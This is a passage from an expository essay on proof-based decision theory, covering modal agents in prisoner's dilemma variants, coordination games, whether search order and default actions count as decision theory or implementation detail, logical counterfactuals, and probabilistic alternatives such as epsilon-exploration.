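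PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to exploit unconditional cooperators, avoids this. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with its copy and with FairBot, and defects against an unconditional cooperator. The second condition needs PA+1 because PrudentBot defects against a defector by default, when its search for a proof of cooperation fails. PA can't prove this failure, so a version that used PA for both conditions would not cooperate with its own copy.

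Modal UDT also tries the outcome worth 3 first, but it still cooperates with its copy, because the conditional claim it needs is provable whether or not any earlier search fails.

Critch and colleagues pose a bounded version of the difficulty as another open problem. They add a third action, E for "encroach", to the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection 1 and mutual encroachment 0, but encroaching always gives a player more if the opponent's action is fixed. An agent called CDEBot should aim for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection if it can't prove that, and encroach if it can't prove either. The problem is to make CDEBot cooperate with DUPOC(k) and defect against EUPOD(k). EUPOD(k) defects if it proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise encroaches.

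With unlimited searches, the equations give a partial answer. If CDEBot looks for mutual cooperation in PA and for mutual defection in PA+1, it cooperates with FairBot. Against an unbounded EUPOD that searches in PA, both players encroach, because EUPOD can't prove that CDEBot's search for mutual cooperation failed. If EUPOD also searches in PA+1, both defect and get 1 each. So strengthening CDEBot alone isn't enough, and nobody has shown how to extend this to proofs of limited length.

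### Several possible agreements

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only agreement that beats mutual defection for both players. Other games have several such agreements, and the players may rank them differently. Barasz and colleagues say that in these games, the natural counterparts of FairBot leave the players with a coordination or bargaining problem and no way to resolve it.

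Take an invented game in which two agents each choose plan X or plan Y. If both choose X, agent 1 gets 3 and agent 2 gets 1. If both choose Y, agent 1 gets 1 and agent 2 gets 3. If they choose different plans, both get 0. Each agent runs this program, with its own order and default:

```
Agent():
    for each plan p in [ORDER]:
        if PA proves that the other agent chooses p, choose p
    return [DEFAULT]
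```

This is a modal agent as defined in *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post that extends the definition to games with more than two actions. Each action has its own formula, and GL must prove that exactly one of the formulas is true.

If both agents try X first, a proof that both choose X would make them do so. By Löb's theorem, both agents choose X, whatever their defaults are. Likewise, if both try Y first, both choose Y. The search order alone determines whether agent 1 gets 3 or 1.

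Now suppose each agent tries its own favourite first, so agent 1 starts with X and agent 2 with Y.

1. If PA were inconsistent, each agent's opening search would succeed, so agent 1 would choose X and agent 2 would choose Y. PA can verify this. A proof that either agent chooses the other's favourite would therefore show that PA is consistent, so there is no such proof.
2. If PA were consistent but proved its own inconsistency, then by step 1 it would prove that agent 1 chooses X and agent 2 chooses Y. Each agent would find the proof about the other and give way, so agent 1 would choose Y and agent 2 would choose X.
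3. PA can verify step 2 as well, but it can't rule out that it proves its own inconsistency. So it can't prove that either agent chooses its own favourite.
4. All four searches fail, and both agents take their defaults.

| Agent 1 tries first | Agent 2 tries first | Defaults of agents 1 and 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | any | 3 and 1 |
| Y | Y | any | 1 and 3 |
| X | Y | X and X | 3 and 1 |
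| X | Y | Y and Y | 1 and 3 |
| X | Y | X and Y | 0 and 0 |
| X | Y | Y and X | 0 and 0 |

A designer who wants a good deal might well choose its favourite both as the plan to try first and as the default. If both designers do this, both agents get 0. Stronger axioms can break the deadlock, but in favour of the other agent. If agent 1 uses PA+2 to search for a proof supporting its second plan, it can prove that agent 2 will fall back on Y. Agent 1 then chooses Y and gets 1, while agent 2 gets 3 without having proved anything.

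Slepnev described a similar dependence in a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. He wrote that games between identical agents with identical payoffs were trivial in that setting, but that the candidate solutions for different algorithms worked only because they "privilege one of the outcomes apriori, like Loebian cooperation". For players with different payoffs, there was "no foothold at all". FairBot's code specifies mutual cooperation as the outcome to look for, and CUPOD's specifies mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, two designers can agree on which of these is better without talking to each other, but in the game with plans X and Y, they would have to settle whose favourite both agents should try first, which is the same bargaining problem again.

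## Are search order and default actions decision theory or implementation detail?

In the game with plans X and Y, both agents reason from sound axioms, but who gets 3 and who gets 1 can depend on the order in which their designers listed the plans. People can disagree about whether a theory of rational choice should cover that order. One view is that the order is only a programming detail. Another is that an agent's search is part of what "the consequences of an action" means. A third is that the order matters only because of a mistake about the word "if" in "if I do this, the payoff is that".

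### Ways of computing the best action

Someone who regards order and default as implementation detail can argue as follows:

1. Updateless decision theory consists of one instruction: take the action, or adopt the policy, with the best consequences.
2. Search order, stopping rules and default actions are means of finding that action.
3. Programs that find the same answer by different means implement the same theory.

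Step 3 matches how people usually talk about algorithms. In the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Fallenstein used the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. A route's length doesn't depend on the program searching for it, so one can measure how close a quick program comes to the best route. Fallenstein had hoped to find a similar description of the best solution to a decision problem, which practical algorithms could then approximate.

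Some results about proof-based agents fit this picture. Highest-first search and the chicken rule work differently but have the same optimality guarantee. The version of modal UDT that Slepnev posted as cousin_it lets the agent take any action if its search finds nothing, and break ties in any way. Slepnev intended it for "fair" problems, in which every action provably leads to at least one outcome.

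Reordering a proof search can change an agent's action without changing anything provable about the offer. In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves that any program that takes the $10 gets 10, whatever order the agent searches in. But an agent that first looks for a proof that taking the $10 pays 0 may take the $5.

A defender can reply that this agent is a faulty implementation, like a route-finding program that returns a long route. The reply works if something other than the agent's search determines which action is best. In the five-and-ten problem, one can replace the agent with a program that always takes the $10 and run the universe to see the result. Fallenstein asked Slepnev what his agent added to this simpler method in such cases. Slepnev answered "Admittedly, not much", though his agent would also detect if the universe called a different program that provably returned the same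 value.

Step 1 is also less clear than it looks. Another commenter on Slepnev's post wrote the instruction as an axiom: if one action leads to a higher payoff than a second action, the agent doesn't take the second. "Leads to" meant plain implication. A reply derived a contradiction, which for the five-and-ten problem runs like this:

1. Suppose the agent takes the $10. Then "if the agent takes the $5, it gets 1,000,000" is true, because its premise is false. By the axiom, the agent doesn't take the $10.
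2. Suppose the agent takes the $5. It is true that the $5 leads to 5 and the $10 leads to 10. By the axiom, the agent doesn't take the $5.
3. The agent takes one of the two notes, so the axiom is false.

The derivation needs a possible payoff above $10, because otherwise taking the $10 satisfies the axiom. In general, though, no action satisfies "take the action with the best consequences" if plain implication determines an action's consequences. Proof-based agents avoid the contradiction because they act only on implications they have proved. The reply recommended keeping the axiom out of the agent's reasoning about how the outcome depends on its decision. An agent that reads its own source code can't fully follow this advice, because the code contains its decision rule.

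### Consequences defined by the agent's own search

The case for counting order and default as part of the theory starts from the agent's place in the world:

1. A deterministic agent takes one action, and running the world shows what follows from that action only.
2. To choose, the agent also needs payoffs for the actions it won't take.
3. These payoffs come from the agent's own method of working them out.
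4. Search order and default are parts of that method, so they are parts of the theory.

Fallenstein suggested something like step 3 in the comments on Slepnev's post. Suppose the search finds that action 1 leads to 5 and action 2 leads to 1,000. Slepnev's argument shows that the agent takes action 2 and gets 1,000, but it doesn't show in the same sense that action 1 would have led to 5. According to Fallenstein, that claim "has no clear meaning" except that the search found the theorem. Fallenstein didn't think this made Slepnev's agent choose badly, except where the proofs were too long to find. A separate comment objected that if "could" is tied so closely to the agent's own program, it is hard to say how close a program comes to the best possible choice. Slepnev replied that the people who set the problem can see where the world ends and the agent begins, so they can run different agents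 and compare the results.

Soares and Fallenstein make a related argument in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent's preferences don't determine which action is best without a method for evaluating the actions it doesn't take. They call the preferences and the method together an "optimization target". Their example is an agent that follows causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its physical effects and holds everything else fixed. The agent is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, and it can rewrite its code before or after the copying.

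If the agent rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, both copies will cooperate and each will get 2 instead of 1, so causal decision theory recommends the rewrite. After the copying, a rewrite would affect only one of the two, so the theory recommends leaving the code alone. The agent has the same preferences both times, but it evaluates its alternatives starting from a different moment.

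This supports making some method for evaluating alternatives part of the theory. Including search order goes further and makes the theory depend on arbitrary choices, such as the proof-length limit or the rule that ties go to the higher-numbered action. It is hard to believe that reversing a tie rule changes what would have happened.

Under step 3, the agent also can't evaluate an action wrongly. If "the $10 leads to 0" means only that the search found a proof of it, an agent that takes the $5 for this reason has evaluated the $10 correctly. We can still criticise the agent by running a different agent in its place, but that standard doesn't come from the first agent's search.

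*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a framework for learning agents that are part of the world they predict, makes the method for evaluating changes of behaviour explicit. Classical game theory assumes that when one player changes its policy, the others keep theirs. The paper treats this as one possible assumption among several, and a poor one if the agents' policies are functionally related. It defines an "embedded equilibrium" as a set of policies that are best responses to each other under a commonly agreed method for evaluating such changes. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium. Stating the method openly, instead of leaving it implicit in a search, removes the accidental constants, but the players still have to agree on a method.

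### Is plain implication the wrong "if"?

The third view accepts that search order changes what these agents do, and blames the sentences they search for:

1. To choose, an agent must compare what would happen under each action, including those it won't take.
2. In a deterministic world, it is logically impossible for the agent to take those other actions.
3. Plain implication makes every claim with a false premise true, so it can't distinguish good claims about rejected actions from bad ones.
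4. Search order and default matter because they determine which of these true claims the agent uses. With the right conditional, there would be nothing for them to determine.

Soares and Fallenstein call claims about what would follow from something logically impossible "counterpossibles". Their example is that Internet security would fail if P were equal to NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly could also be solved quickly. They observe that this claim would still seem right after someone proved that P is not equal to NP. But under plain implication, any "if" statement with a false condition is true, so it would be just as true that Internet security would improve if P were equal to NP.

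Their program that always returns Low supports step 4 better than the five-and-ten problem does. Modal UDT's search selects either High or Med as the program's best action, depending on which it checks first. In the five-and-ten problem, changing the search order also changes the agent, so arguably it changes the facts. But this program returns Low whatever the order, and the same sentences about it are provable, so only the verdict changes.

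A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* blames spurious proofs on using a "logical-if" in place of a "counterfactual-if", and finds it unsurprising that this substitution has limits. The wiki page *5-and-10*, last edited in March 2026, also introduces the problem as a question about how to construct a theory of logical counterfactuals.

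The main objection is that there is no agreed replacement. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method for evaluating counterpossibles that would suit decision theory. One candidate they discuss is a diagram with a node for the output of each algorithm. The agent's node is set to the action being evaluated, and the effects are worked out from there. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, both players' actions depend on the same node, so they change together. But this method requires recognising when two programs are the same algorithm, even if they are in different programming languages. It is also unclear how setting the node should affect a program that merely behaves similarly to the agent.

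Garrabrant's conjecture used proof length to pick out the right counterfactuals. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* answers it with the universe in which PA proves that action 1 leads to 0, although action 1 would yield 10. The post argues that we should trust our intuition that 0 isn't a real consequence of action 1, though a defender of the conjecture could say that intuition is unreliable in such strange cases. Another post, *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, tries to avoid supposing anything inconsistent, but describes its scheme as informal and leaves the formal version for later.

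Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible premise a counterpossible. On David Lewis's 1973 account, all counterpossibles are true. Timothy Williamson has defended this view, while Francesco Berto and others have argued against it. If Lewis and Williamson are right, replacing plain implication with the ordinary counterfactual wouldn't help the agent, because "if I took the $10, I would get 0" would still be true. Formal work on the subject continues, for example in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

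Demski and Garrabrant question whether correct counterfactuals exist. They point out that correct answers seem easy to write down from outside a problem, because whoever wrote the problem has already divided the universe into an agent and everything else. They also don't think calling counterfactuals subjective solves the problem, since intelligent agents must be doing something when they make decisions. Soares and Fallenstein would like to know which laws of logic fail when a program returns something it doesn't return, but they aren't sure the question is meaningful.

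The lack of a replacement weakens step 4, because nobody can yet check whether a better conditional would make search order irrelevant, but it doesn't show that plain implication is the right conditional. Slepnev hoped in 2010 that results like his would instead remove the need for separate theories of counterfactuals.

### A test

The disagreement is partly about what "implementation detail" means. Here, a feature of an agent is an implementation detail if changing it, with the rest of the design fixed, never changes the agent's payoff on any problem that rewards only the action taken.

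Without the last condition, almost nothing would pass, because, as Slepnev pointed out, a universe can inspect the agent's code and penalise any solution it contains. A commenter compared three kinds of universe. The first examines the agent's program and its intermediate steps, the second reads a number the agent has written down and analyses the handwriting, and the third only reads the number. The first two could reward an agent for its variable names or its handwriting. The test uses only the third kind, the provably extensional problems.

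By Benson-Tilsen's lemma, the order of later payoffs makes no difference to an agent that stores one payoff per action. The lemma assumes that PA proves each action's true payoff, but the result holds without this assumption if the lists are finite, because PA proves either no payoff for an action, exactly one, or all of them. The order of later payoffs therefore doesn't affect what the agent stores, and since PA can verify this, it doesn't affect what PA proves about the agent either.

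In modal UDT, the order of the later outcomes matters. Suppose the loop tries outcomes 10, 0 and 5 in that order, and the two actions provably yield 5 and 0. The agent finds no proof that either action leads to 10, then finds a proof that one leads to 0, and takes that action. The order encodes the agent's preferences, so changing it changes what the agent prefers.

For an agent that stores one payoff per action, the order in which it tries payoffs is more than an implementation detail, because the first payoff tried can decide whether the agent takes the $5 or the $10. With the chicken rule, the order is only an implementation detail, because the agent reaches its payoff search only if no action has more than one provable payoff.

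Tie-breaking fails for the same storing agent if both lists start with 0. In modal UDT, the order of the actions is the tie rule. It doesn't affect the payoff if PA proves what each action yields, but in the consistency problem it determines whether the payoff is 10 or 0.

The default action affects what Demski and Garrabrant's agent does, because the agent takes whichever note is not its default if its search is long enough. Modal UDT never reaches its default if PA proves what each action yields, but it can on other problems where the payoff depends only on the action. For example, suppose that action 1 pays 10 and action 2 pays 0 if PA+1 is consistent, and that the payoffs are swapped otherwise. The agent searches in PA and lists action 1 first.

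1. If PA proved that action 1 leads to 10, the agent would take action 1 and PA could verify this. PA would then prove that PA+1 is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.
2. If PA proved that action 2 leads to 10, the agent would take action 2 and get 0. If PA proved that action 1 leads to 0, the agent would take action 1 and get 10. PA is sound, so it proves neither.
3. The remaining question is whether action 2 leads to 0. Imagine that PA were consistent but proved its own inconsistency. An inconsistent PA would make the agent take action 1, so PA would prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. The search for "action 1 leads to 10" would fail, but "action 2 leads to 10" would be provable. The agent would take action 2 and get 10, since PA+1 would be inconsistent.
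4. PA can verify step 3. So if it proved that action 2 leads to 0, it would also prove that the imagined case doesn't occur, meaning that if PA proves its own inconsistency, it is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, PA would prove its own inconsistency, which soundness rules out.
5. All four searches fail. The agent gets 10 if its default is action 1 and 0 if it is action 2.

**Proof length** fails for any ordinary program, because a universe can make its honest proofs too long for one limit and short enough for a higher one. The table shows whether changing each feature can change the payoff:

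| Feature | Design | If PA proves every action's payoff | On all problems that reward only the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later payoffs | one stored payoff per action | no | no |
| Later outcomes | modal UDT | yes | yes |
| First payoff | one stored payoff per action | yes | yes |
| First payoff | the same, with the chicken rule | no | no |
| Tie rule | one stored payoff, lists starting with 0 | yes | yes |
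| Order of actions | modal UDT | no | yes |
| Default | Demski and Garrabrant's agent | yes | yes |
| Default | modal UDT | no | yes |
| Length limit | collects every proof | yes, until it is high enough | yes |

So whether a feature is implementation detail depends on the design around it. The strict test is also harsh on length limits, since even a route-finding program would fail it if more time gave it a better route. A looser test would ignore any dependence that disappears as the agent gets more resources. If PA proves every action's payoff, an agent that collects every proof within its length limit passes the looser test, because it gets the best payoff once the limit is high enough. Demski and Garrabrant's agent fails it, because a long search makes it take the $5 and a longer one doesn't correct this.

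Extra axioms have a similar effect. By the optimality theorem, modal UDT gets the best outcome on any provably extensional problem if it searches in PA+n for a large enough n. The order of actions and the default then make no difference to the payoff. The looser test therefore supports treating both as implementation details in modal UDT, but not the order of outcomes.

### Where the test gives no verdict

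The test doesn't cover Fallenstein's odd counterfactual, in which the payoff of action 1 depends on what PA proves about the agent, or games between agents that read each other's code. In such games, a limit on proof length can also stop mattering once it is high enough, as when DUPOC(k) plays its copy. Duclaux and colleagues prove this while assuming less than earlier proofs did about how efficiently the proof system can check its own proofs.

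Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game of Slepnev's that is harder to classify. A person and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person expects the agent to predict their choice and writes 9. The agent predicts the 9 and writes 1.

If the 9 had been written on a rock, the agent's payoff would depend only on its action, and writing 1 would be best. But the person wrote 9 because of how the agent decides, so an agent with a different decision procedure might have faced a different number. In the comments on Slepnev's 2010 post, Fallenstein made the same distinction between a 9 that someone left after reasoning about the agent and one that would have been there anyway.

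To apply the test, someone must also decide where the agent's slot in the universe is. One comment on Slepnev's post rewrites Newcomb's problem so that the universe calls two programs, agent1() and agent2(), which are equivalent to the agent but have different code. The universe then doesn't contain the agent itself, so the agent has to work out that its action determines the payoff. For example, agent1() could be the predictor's copy and agent2() could make the choice, with both returning 1, for taking only the closed box.

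| What the slot covers | Closed box alone | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| both programs | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| only agent2() | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |

Both versions reward only the action of whatever program is in the slot, but the best action differs between them. The code of the universe doesn't determine which version to use. Choosing one means deciding what would change if the agent acted differently, and on the third view, plain implication can't answer that question.

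### Do probabilities remove the dependence?

An agent could estimate probabilities instead of searching for proofs, and take the action with the highest conditional expected payoff. It would still depend on arbitrary choices, though in a different way.

Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent that knows its own code should then be certain of its own action, and every other action has probability 0. For an outcome B and an action A that the agent won't take, the formula gives

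P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A) = 0/0,

which is undefined. The agent needs some rule for this case, and that rule acts as a default. A commenter on cousin_it's post noted that the chicken rule avoids the problem by keeping these conditional probabilities well defined.

A little uncertainty about the hardware also makes the probabilities well defined, but not necessarily sensible. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that takes the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes that action, it has been damaged, so the action looks bad. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent 95% certain it faces a five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%.

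One suggested remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with at least some small probability. If it plays similar games often enough, it can learn what each action yields. How well this works may depend on the exploration rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent normally takes the $5. In 0.1% of games, a hardware fault makes it take the $10 and does $20 of damage, leaving it with −$10. The agent also sometimes takes the $10 deliberately to explore, and it can't tell afterwards whether a fault or exploration was the cause.

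| Games in which it explores the $10 | Average payoff when it takes the $10 | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | $5 |
| 0.2% | 3.33 | $5 |
| 0.4% | 6 | $10 |

The agent switches to the $10 only if it explores in more than 0.3% of games. If it had normally taken the $10 from the start, it would keep taking it at any of these rates. So below 0.3%, its initial habit determines its choice, much as a default does.

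Proposals for combining proofs with uncertainty have a similar problem. In the 2010 thread, a commenter suggested that the agent prove claims of the form "if X and A()=a, then U()=u", where X is an unproved assumption, and then average the payoffs for each action, giving more weight to shorter assumptions. Slepnev pointed out that X could be "false", which is very short and implies every payoff. A commenter on cousin_it's post suggested that the agent prove lower bounds on its expected payoff instead. There are infinitely many possible bounds, so the commenter concluded that the agent would have to stop after a limited time, which brings back the length limit.

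Exploration also works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing about its normal choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent that is too sure of its action should take a different one, which is close to the chicken rule. But an unpredictable action may have a different payoff from the same action taken as a policy. In their example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may not think it worth punishing, so stealing looks profitable when the applicant explores, even though an applicant who stole as a policy wouldn't get the job.
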